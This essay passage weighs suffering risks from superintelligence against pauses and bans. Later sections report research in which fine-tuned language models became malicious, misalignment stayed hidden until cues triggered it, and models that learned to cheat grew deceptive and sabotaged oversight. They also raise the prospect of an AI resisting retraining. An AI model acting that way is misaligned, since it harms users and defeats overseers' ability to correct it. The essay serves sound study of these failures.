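Humans in control of AI could cause terrible suffering, and Vinding considers it unclear whether human control generally makes suffering risks better or worse. Supporters of a pause usually want it so that safety research can catch up and humans can stay in control. This reasoning relies on what Vinding calls a "doom vs. non-doom" dichotomy, in which humanity either loses control and goes extinct, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. He thinks the dichotomy isn't accurate even as a first approximation.

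He gives two reasons for pessimism about humans. People have serious moral failings, and futures under human control would probably still contain competition, which can push people into things few of them want. He concludes that preventing horrific outcomes is about equally urgent whether humans or AIs are in charge.

In his contribution to the symposium, MacAskill distinguished four aims that the word "doom" lumps together: ensuring that intelligent life from Earth has any future, making human-controlled futures more likely, making human-controlled futures better, and making AI-controlled futures better. A pause to preserve human control mainly makes human-controlled futures more likely, while fail-safe research improves AI-controlled ones. Someone who isn't sure that human control reduces suffering may reasonably put more effort into improving both kinds of future than into making human-controlled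 ones more likely.

Vinding cites Tomasik's *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* as evidence of how open the question is. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would in expectation result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. It need not be superintelligent, but the comparison is about who would shape the future that follows.

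Tomasik gives no argument for the number and says that most of the figures on his list are quick intuitive guesses. A footnote on a different question, whether the effective altruism movement reduces suffering, shows some of his thinking. He fears that humans with ambitious ideals will fill the universe with conscious beings, some of whom will suffer, but he also thinks that some uncontrolled AIs would pursue goals fanatically and cause even more suffering. He finds long-run effects so hard to predict that even a movement wholly devoted to reducing suffering might have no more than a 60 to 65% chance of succeeding. His 2014 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, also leaves the comparison between controlled and uncontrolled AI for further study.

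The 52% therefore shows little more than that one well-informed person was undecided. It also doesn't measure how much human control would change the amount of suffering. Someone could be almost evenly split between thinking that human control would prevent an enormous amount of suffering and thinking that it would cause an enormous amount. For that person, finding out which is true would be extremely valuable.

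In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives only 5% to nearly the same claim, which he judges by what he would believe after ten more years of thought. In *My beliefs*, his reason was that uncontrolled AGI would probably result in no suffering at all. Even a flourishing civilization with a little suffering would contain more than a lifeless universe. He is much more optimistic than Tomasik about space colonization, so his low figure doesn't come from expecting humans to create a hellish future.

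These estimates are evidence against the assumption that keeping humans in control is enough to reduce suffering, but not against forgoing superintelligence, because they compare two scenarios that both include an AGI. If human-controlled and uncontrolled AI were equally dangerous, a person would have some reason to want neither. In his list, Tomasik gives a 72% probability that human-inspired space colonization, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents, which also supports wanting neither. Vinding's argument thus supports both people who reject a short pause because it doesn't go far enough and people who reject it in favour of worst-case research.

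That alone doesn't justify forgoing superintelligence, however, because without it humans stay in charge, along with the moral failings and competition that worry Vinding. The case for forgoing it depends on how futures with superintelligence of either kind compare with a human future without it, and neither Tomasik nor Stafforini gives a probability for that.

### Cooperating with people who want a flourishing future

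Althaus and Gloor advise people concerned about vast suffering to cooperate with those who hope for a long human future in space, which is another reason to prefer shaping superintelligence to banning it. They imagine a future with 10^35 happy beings and 10^25 unhappy ones. Someone who holds the total view would gladly help to prevent the unhappy lives, but would think a permanent ban that did so by preventing the whole future destroyed almost everything of value. Both groups can therefore work together on worst-case safety research, whereas those who hope for a long future have a strong reason to resist a campaign for a permanent ban.

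That resistance could be damaging, because some of the people who hope for such a future build AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk needs AI companies to adopt its proposals, and it planned to ask its contacts there for comments. The companies might be less willing to listen to a group that also campaigned to shut down their most ambitious work. This kind of cooperation is a form of moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less in return for something they care about more.

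But this reason applies mainly to a permanent ban. Many people who want a flourishing future, including symposium participant and PauseAI supporter Greg Colbourn, also want a moratorium because they fear extinction. As with MIRI's proposal, a suffering-focused group could work with them until the question of lifting the moratorium arose. A defender of forgoing superintelligence could also reply that most people alive today have little interest in filling the galaxy and are potential partners too, and that polls suggest many of them would welcome a ban.

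### How a pause could backfire

Knutsson points out that measures against one risk can increase another, so people should judge risks together. Vinding thinks a pause may be such a measure. He finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would be beneficial overall according to nearly all impartial value systems, including those that give suffering no special priority. He considers most advocates of a pause overconfident, but he refers readers to a critic rather than examining the question in detail.

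In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose argues that the theoretical alignment research done before modern AI systems did very little to help people align powerful AI, and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She doesn't expect alignment research to go well during a pause. Colbourn disagrees in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, saying that researchers could do at least five years of useful safety work before they came close to running out. Much of that work would use existing systems, so a halt to new ones wouldn't force researchers back to pure theory. Belrose's objection also matters less to someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, unless the ban fails and leaves people unprepared.

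Other critics fear that a temporary pause would never end. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, and people worried about their jobs might want to keep the restrictions. Someone who wants to forgo superintelligence would consider a permanent pause a benefit.

The fear most directly relevant to suffering is that a pause would let more groups catch up with the leading developers. It came up in replies to St Jules, though his opening comment at the symposium was not about pauses. He saw no value in creating happy people for their own sake. He argued that preventing extinction would save the billions now alive, but that if humanity survives, its descendants could be far more numerous, so it seemed better to focus on making their lives go well.

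A supporter of a moratorium replied that the two aims were compatible. In this view, a global moratorium on superintelligence was the way to secure humanity's survival for at least the next decade. It would also reduce suffering risks from superintelligence and give people time to prevent those that humans might cause, for instance by keeping factory farming out of space. This is plausible, but a moratorium doesn't stop other changes. If it permits AI just short of superintelligence, a ruler who already has great power might use that AI to seize more, and people might later lose the choice that the moratorium was meant to preserve.

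A sceptic accepted that a moratorium might help but, citing Vinding, doubted that it was the best use of extra effort. The sceptic also worried that a pause would give more groups time to build AGI, leading to several powerful AI systems that might fight one another. Suppose one developer is two years ahead of five rivals. If everyone stops training larger systems for three years but keeps building data centres and studying published research, all six may be ready to start at the same level when the pause ends. The sceptic is right that a pause of this kind could let more groups catch up. Whether six rivals would cause more suffering than one winner depends on how dangerous conflict between AI systems is and what the single winner would have done.

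The supporter answered that this wouldn't be a true pause. A true one would create a global taboo, so that as few people worked on AGI as now work on eugenics. This stricter pause would avoid much of the danger, but it would also be harder to achieve. The answer describes what campaigners should ask for, but Vinding's doubts are about realistic pauses, and a campaign for a worldwide taboo might end in a weak agreement that limits only the largest training runs.

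The sceptic argued that groups could still use a pause to catch up on existing research and build up their energy supplies and data centres, so more of them would reach the frontier once it was lifted. The supporter replied that a realistic moratorium would stay in place until there was global consensus to accept whatever risk remained. Colbourn's own post likewise calls for a global, indefinite halt. A long halt doesn't by itself stop groups from catching up, but it delays the point at which this becomes dangerous and gives countries time to agree on how to proceed together. A permanent ban would prevent that danger for as long as it held, so its defenders have a better reply to the sceptic than defenders of a pause do. If the ban collapsed after forty years, though, there could be more groups able to race than ever.

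The sceptic then asked about such a collapse, and whether one country might opt out and others follow. The supporter replied that the superpowers mattered most and could enforce the agreement against others. That is reasonable while superintelligence requires huge data centres, but enforcement would be harder if cheaper methods appeared, and it offers no protection if a superpower itself leaves. The sceptic also asked whether anyone should trust the world's assessment of suffering risks, even if it reached consensus. The supporter conceded the point and said only that the arrangement would be far better than the present situation. The concession matters for anyone whose main concern is suffering, because a consensus that AI won't kill humans might be enough to end the moratorium.

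The supporter's last objection was that Vinding hadn't justified the claim that AI-controlled and human-controlled outcomes are about equally urgent. Superintelligence would be much more powerful than humanity, the supporter said, so it would probably cause suffering on a much larger scale. The premise about power is convincing if the alternative is humans without superintelligence. But Vinding's human-controlled futures can include humans who command superintelligence, and their power to cause suffering could be just as great. The objection is therefore a better argument against building superintelligence at all than for keeping it under human control. It also addresses only the scale of the suffering. The supporter would still need to show how probable each outcome is, because an outcome a thousand times worse but ten thousand times less likely adds less to the expected total.

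## The case that forgoing superintelligence costs too much

If humanity needs superintelligence to settle space, giving it up permanently would prevent an enormous number of future people from existing. It could also deprive people alive now of treatments that might let them live much longer. Nick Bostrom has written about both losses, in papers published 23 years apart.

### Future people who would never live

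In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10^10 people, about 10^23 people could live there at once. More than 10^13 lives would then be lost for every second of delay. He put the loss at about 10^29 lives per second if human minds can run on computers.

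Bostrom concluded that people who hold the total view should put safety first, even though this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He therefore thinks that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is 1% of a billion years.

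Waiting also has dangers, such as nuclear war. Binder (2021) weighs these against the risk from AI in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as another year of other dangers would lower it. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

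On the total view, forgoing superintelligence is much worse than delaying it, because the loss is permanent. Suppose that without superintelligence, 10^10 people live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, each for about a century. That makes about 10^17 lives, compared with 10^30 in a settled supercluster. Even if superintelligence had only a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the settled supercluster, and otherwise killed everyone, the expected number of lives would be 10^24, ten million times as many as without it. Someone who holds the total view might wait thousands of years for better odds, but could hardly accept never building it.

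This calculation assumes that humanity can't settle space without superintelligence and that the future lives would be good. Bostrom considers the second assumption modest, because a civilization able to settle the supercluster would probably also be able to give its members at least minimally good lives. But it might not do so, just as rich countries could afford to treat farm animals far better than they do. The supercluster has room for 10^30 lives, whether happy or miserable, so the possible harm is as large as the possible loss. Some people deny that the absence of those happy lives would be a loss at all, a dispute covered in a later section.

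### Living people who would die sooner

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular individuals. In 2003 Bostrom argued that someone who holds this view should care about speed as well as safety, since people now alive can benefit only if the technology arrives before they die. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) develops this idea in a series of models. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

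His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth and the age of a typical person today. With it, he assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that launching kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

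(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The threshold also assumes that a year in the distant future is worth as much as next year. Bostrom discounts future years by 3% annually in a later model, and applying that rate to the simple comparison lowers the threshold from 97% to about 44%.

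Medical progress without superintelligence would also lower the threshold. If ordinary research has a 20% chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years, forgoing superintelligence gives them 312 years on average, and the threshold falls to about 78%.

Even on Bostrom's assumptions, people shouldn't necessarily launch when the risk is just below the threshold, because they could wait for it to fall further. Suppose the risk is 50% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In his model, the best wait is then about nine years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and about a fifth of the people now alive have died. Any further delay would lose more years of life than it saved. In most of the cases he considers, the best wait is less than ten years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

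Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good once developers have a system they could deploy, because they could then test the actual system. He advises moving quickly to that point and being prepared to slow down there. He therefore opposes forgoing superintelligence, but not every pause. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on one of his earlier interviews, he thinks never building AGI would be tragic, and that humanity might overshoot and never build it, though this is unlikely.

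Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, which include digital minds with moral status. He considers these matters important but harder to analyse. In a note that opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that anyone deciding on the best timing overall would have to consider other factors. He also told readers that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. These omissions matter a lot to someone worried about suffering risks, because most of the potential victims are future beings, many of them digital.

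### Priority to the worst off

Many people think that helping someone matters more the worse off that person is. Bostrom argues that this favours launching superintelligence earlier, because people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose if it kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer launch. This argument should interest people with suffering-focused values, who usually care especially about those in the worst condition.

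One objection is that people who reach about seventy have had a full life, so extra years should go to the young, who can wait. Bostrom replies that long lives seem less appealing than they might be because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people value more time highly. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

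### Adding suffering to the model

Death is the worst outcome in Bostrom's models. Several readers objected that medicine capable of keeping people healthy for centuries could also keep them alive in torment. The following extension of the simple model includes this possibility. The extension is not Bostrom's, and its probabilities are invented for illustration.

Suppose launching superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 1% chance of making everyone suffer for 1,400 years. The remaining 89% is the chance of 1,400 good years, so launching gives

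0.89 × 1,400 = 1,246 expected good years, and

0.01 × 1,400 = 14 expected years of suffering.

If one year of suffering cancels 10 good years, 140 good years are lost and 1,106 remain, so launching is still far better than the 40 years people would have without it. If one year of suffering cancels 100 good years, 1,400 are lost and the total is −154, so forgoing is better. The two choices are equal when one year of suffering cancels about 86 good years.

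The answer is just as sensitive to the estimated chance of the suffering outcome. If that chance is 0.1%, the weight would have to exceed about 870 for forgoing to be better, while at 5% a weight of 17 would be enough. Someone who uses a weight of 100 should refuse to launch if the chance is 1% but accept if it is 0.8%, and nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely.

The example also leaves out any suffering that would occur without superintelligence. If the average person would spend one of the 40 years in equally bad suffering without superintelligence, and superintelligence would prevent this whenever it went well, the break-even weight rises from about 86 to about 93.

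Including digital minds changes the result much more. Suppose the bad outcome also contains 100 digital minds for every person now alive, each suffering for 1,400 years. The expected suffering per living person rises from 14 years to 1,414. Launching is then worse even if a year of suffering cancels only one good year. The total view would also count any happy digital minds in the good outcome, which could reverse this result, but someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry would not give them comparable weight. Bostrom's decision to set digital minds aside can therefore matter more than the exact suffering weight.

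Taking suffering into account also weakens the argument that giving priority to the worst off favours developing superintelligence. Bostrom gives extra weight to people who are badly off today. But anyone who suffered for 1,400 years would be worse off than almost anyone alive now, so giving priority to whoever ends up worst off could favour forgoing superintelligence.

### Objections to counting only the living

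In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a reckless policy look attractive while leaving himself room to disown it by saying he only worked out what follows from a person-affecting view. Häggström, who considers Bostrom a major influence, thinks he should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he has defended the general practice of working out what a moral view implies without endorsing it. But he also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and a policymaker may remember that more easily than the limits of the analysis.

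Häggström also objects that the models count people's well-being and largely ignore what they want. He suggests that most people would be appalled at accepting even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Many also care about generations not yet born. One reader tested the case where people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait almost 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Even a modest concern for future people therefore makes the wait much longer, though it still doesn't support waiting forever.

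Häggström also criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority. Bostrom has answered similar complaints by saying that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't show that anyone may impose the risk on people who refuse it. A majority vote wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since the future beings at risk in Knutsson's argument can't vote.

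Another reader objects to how the model adds up lives. If launching superintelligence were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years. The simple model would therefore rank this above forgoing superintelligence, which gives everyone 40. Bostrom notes that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which could explain why the certain deaths seem worse than a 97% chance that everyone dies. But if the risky launch failed, no one would survive, so anyone who cares about humanity's future has a reason to consider it the worse of the two.

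### Whether impartial ethics supports delay

The 2003 argument for putting safety first assumes that a catastrophe would destroy almost all future value. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would do this, because nobody would be left to settle the galaxies, but that an AI catastrophe might not. An AI that replaced humanity might settle the galaxies itself, and the AIs living there could be conscious and have good lives. For utilitarians who count all sentient beings equally, the loss would then be much smaller than the usual case for delay assumes. The contributor thinks this case relies on a preference for the human species.

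If so, the clearest remaining harm from delay is to people alive today. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of wiping out humanity, and a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would then lower everyone's risk of being killed by AI by one percentage point. But about 68 million people a year would die during the pause, or 680 million in all, roughly 8.3% of the world's population. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would lead to far more deaths than it is expected to prevent.

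The last assumption is generous to AI, because even excellent treatments take time to reach everyone. One critic also expected a pause to reduce the risk by well over one percentage point a year, which would reverse the result. Others replied that nobody has shown that an AI civilization would be nearly as valuable as a human one. Its members might not be conscious, and they might care about things that humans consider worthless. The contributor answered that such a civilization might also prove valuable, and that AIs shaped by human data might share many human values.

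The contributor accepts that a utilitarian could support delay if misaligned AI would cause immense suffering. Uncertainty about whether the future would be happy or miserable also counts against taking the risk for someone who gives suffering extra weight. Such a person would prefer an empty galaxy to an even gamble between a trillion happy lives and a trillion equally intense miserable ones. The reasoning is the same as with Beckers's button, which might break a leg or heal one, and it also applies to a civilization that humans control.

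## Whether a nearly aligned or malicious AI could cause vast suffering

Tomasik argues in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an AI that almost shares human values might cause more suffering than one that is indifferent to them. He calls such an AI a near miss, because its goals are close to human values but differ in a way that produces suffering. An AI could also end up with cruel goals. Since 2025 several research teams have found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general.

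### Why a near miss could be worse than indifference

Tomasik starts from an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips don't feel anything, and such an AI has little reason to create beings that do. It might simulate some to help it plan, but it would gain nothing from simulating more than it needed.

An AI that had learned most of what people value would create conscious beings in enormous numbers, because many people hope for a universe full of them. Whether those beings had good lives would depend on whether the AI had also learned what a good life is. If it hadn't, it would keep creating them anyway, because everything would be going well by its own standards.

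In one of Tomasik's examples, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures. The AI's model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it builds abnormal brains, and the creatures have severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

A goal can also leave out well-being altogether. If developers tell an AI to keep as many people alive as it can, for as long as it can, a person in constant agony counts as much as a happy one. The AI has no reason to use resources for pain relief if they could keep one more person alive, and it has a strong reason to stop people from dying even if they beg to die.

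The AI is not trying to cause suffering in either case. Tomasik therefore expects much less suffering per mind than if it were, though the total across many galaxies would still be terrible.

On this argument, the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as alignment research improves. If nobody does any alignment research, nobody tries to give AI human values, so it has almost no chance of narrowly missing them. Perfect research would also prevent a near miss. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between.

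A simple model shows how this could happen. Let *a* be the probability that an AI wants to create minds at all, and *b* the probability that, if it does, it gives them good lives. The probability of a near miss is then

*a* × (1 − *b*).

If research raises both *a* and *b* from 10% to 50%, the probability of a near miss rises from 9% to 25%. If further research raises both to 90%, the probability falls back to 9%. Research that raises only *b* reduces the risk at every stage. This fits Tomasik's advice that people worried about near misses should work on avoiding them instead of trying to speed up or slow down alignment research as a whole.

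Nobody can reliably tell which side of the peak humanity is on. Forgoing superintelligence would avoid the curve entirely, without anyone having to build an indifferent AI that might kill everyone.

The curve leaves out every other way AI could cause suffering, and Tomasik doesn't think near misses are clearly worse overall. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness might still avoid creating minds in extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximizer wouldn't care whether the minds in its simulations suffered. A near miss might also misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created far fewer conscious beings than a well-aligned AI would.

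### Reversing the sign of a goal

The most extreme near miss is an AI that has a perfect description of human values but pursues the opposite. Suppose developers build an AI to maximize *V*, a function that scores every possible future by how good it is, but an error makes it maximize −*V*. The AI would then seek the worst future it could bring about. The more accurately the developers had specified *V*, the worse the result would be. If they had included concern for insects, for instance, the AI would torment insects too. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic.

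He gives a real example of a small error that reversed a message's meaning. In 2016 John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received an email disguised as a Google security warning. When an aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, one of them, Charles Delavan, meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", which helped the attackers get into Podesta's account. Either a correct answer or gibberish would have protected Podesta.

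The risk that an AI's goal is accidentally reversed is especially serious for people who want to prevent suffering. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimizes suffering could then remove at most that millionth, while an AI that maximizes it would create nearly a million times the default amount. If the chance of a reversal is greater than about one in a million, leaving suffering out of the AI's goals would be safer. People who want to maximize happiness have less to fear from a reversal, because the universe has little happiness to lose compared with what it could contain.

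Tomasik himself calls the calculation simplistic. He suspects that concern for suffering does good, at least among people who can study such questions, but he is less sure that developers should write it explicitly into an AI.

OpenAI has already had a sign error of this kind. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. The model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019). Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers used these choices to build a reward score, *r*. They also penalized the model for drifting away from ordinary language. In effect, training maximized

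*r* − *β* × *D*,

where *D* measures the drift and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Reversing the whole expression gives −*r* + *β* × *D*, which rewards drifting and normally produces gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, leaving

−*r* − *β* × *D*.

Training therefore pushed the model towards the text that people would rate lowest, while keeping it in normal English. The labellers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

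The bug shows that a sign error can get past skilled engineers and leave a system able to pursue the opposite of its intended goal. It did little harm because GPT-2 could only write text and couldn't stop anyone from correcting it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

### Designing AI so that errors can't lead to the worst outcomes

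To guard against such errors, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks developers should keep an AI's design far from any design that could create a "hyperexistential" risk. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017), an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines this as a risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains *V* breaks Yudkowsky's rule because changing a single sign would make it maximize −*V*. Other agents could also threaten it with the worst outcome according to *V*.

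Yudkowsky considers having developers add a decoy, so that the AI maximizes *V* + *W*. *W* treats a harmless and otherwise pointless event as the worst possible outcome, such as someone writing a particular string of characters on a piece of paper. If an error reversed the whole sum, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper instead of torturing anyone. But he expects that a capable AI would realize that the only reason anyone might write the string is that the AI's goals forbid it. The AI could most easily prevent the writing by deleting *W*, which would also remove the protection.

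Developers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway, so that the AI had a reason to keep *W*. They would then have to make *W* important enough to be worth a little effort but not so important that the AI neglected everything else. Even this version wouldn't help if the error reversed only *V*.

Yudkowsky would prefer to leave out the information that distinguishes death from fates worse than death. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid affecting the world except in ways its operators had approved. The people labelling its training examples would give death and every worse fate the same label, "bad". If an error reversed the AI's goals, it might kill everyone, but it would have no description of anything worse to aim for. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be close to one that could destroy it. He thinks developers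 can stay much further away from fates worse than death, because those are a far smaller target.

One reader of the entry pointed out that an AI that regards all terrible outcomes as equally bad can't choose the lesser evil, so it would refuse to let a patient in agony die. The safeguard could therefore produce the AI described above, which preserves life and ignores well-being, though this matters less if the AI does only narrow tasks. Another reader doubted that anyone could teach an AI what people value without teaching it what they hate. To learn that people value being free of pain, for example, the AI has to compare that with being in pain.

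Language models make the second problem worse. They learn from huge amounts of human writing, much of it about cruelty, before developers train them to be helpful. A model that can describe torture won't necessarily try to torture anyone, but recent experiments suggest that a little bad training can make a model act on some of what it has learned.

### Language models that became malicious

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on answers to about 6,000 coding requests. The answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, praising Nazis and offering dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

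*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and showed that bad advice has the same effect. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They then tested each copy on 44 other prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on incorrect answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

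Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers, and it became misaligned. A reward is a number, so it carries much less information than a written answer. They infer that general malice is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

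Rates of misalignment after fine-tuning on bad advice vary widely. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned six smaller models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat, and only one became noticeably misaligned, with a rate of 18%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also varies across questions within a single model.

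A technique called inoculation prompting prevents much of this misalignment. Developers train the model on examples that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried this with training answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English after they removed the instruction.

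They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on examples of insecure code, cheating on tasks and unpopular tastes in art and music. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. Most of these researchers work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Anthropic has used the technique to train its own models.

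However, training that appears to prevent this misalignment may only hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of such training by asking models ordinary questions, then adding cues that resembled the bad training examples, such as a request to write the answer in a coding format.

| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
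|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 8.7% on a question about a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% |

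Inoculation had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, all written in an unusual format. When they asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation reduced the rate to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. Restoring the inoculation instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases. A differently worded inoculation worked better.

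Results were also more encouraging when models learned from their own answers, which is closer to how companies use inoculation. In one GPT-4.1 experiment, this cut misalignment under the original instruction from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar instructions no longer triggered misalignment.

Later work has reduced the problem but not solved it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes inoculation prompting as the leading defence, although restoring or paraphrasing the instruction can bring the misalignment back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to do this if it produces internal activity similar to that produced by the inoculation instruction. Measuring this similarity might help developers find dangerous prompts before users do. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*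 (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training, which reduced misalignment outside the field of the bad examples from 41% to 17%, about as much as ordinary inoculation did.

### From language models to a superintelligence

These experiments show that developers can give an AI a malicious character without meaning to, and that ordinary tests may not reveal it. The model can draw on what it has already learned from human writing, so malicious goals are somewhat more plausible than they would be if someone had to design them from scratch.

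The experiments don't show that a superintelligence would want to cause suffering. Suggesting a bank robbery counts as misaligned but doesn't imply a wish to torment anyone. Most of the fine-tuned models also gave harmless answers to many questions, whereas an AI that deliberately caused vast suffering would probably have to pursue a cruel goal consistently for a long time. Malicious statements in a conversation are weak evidence that a model has such a goal.

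The training was also unusually bad. Wang and colleagues found that data written by real people caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, at least on standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues call their own experiments small-scale and artificial.

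A superintelligence might be harder to repair than today's models. Developers can retrain current models whenever they like, but an AI able to protect its goals could resist retraining. A malicious character that is a nuisance in a chatbot would be far more dangerous if it were present when an AI gained that ability.

### Whether such errors are too unlikely to matter

In an online discussion, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, one participant argued that the probability of a reversed sign causing the worst outcome was close to zero. The AI would need a correct description of human values and nearly perfect engineering, with the reversed sign as the only serious flaw. Any other serious flaw would probably make it use people as fuel or building material. Yudkowsky's view that fates worse than death are a small target supports this argument.

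The argument is strong against a perfectly reversed goal but weaker against near misses in general. An AI with a mistaken idea of happiness could cause suffering without aiming at it. Developers also don't choose goals at random. If they aim at human values, goals close to those values become much more likely than their share of all possible goals would suggest, just as a darts player who aims at the 20 hits the neighbouring 1 and 5 much more often than equally large sections elsewhere on the board.

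Developers might also notice the error in time. A participant in the same discussion had often reversed a sign by mistake, and the usual result was a system that learned nothing. This person estimated a chance of under one in a million that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Another participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000, but still worried about careless developers and systems that learn faster than people expect.

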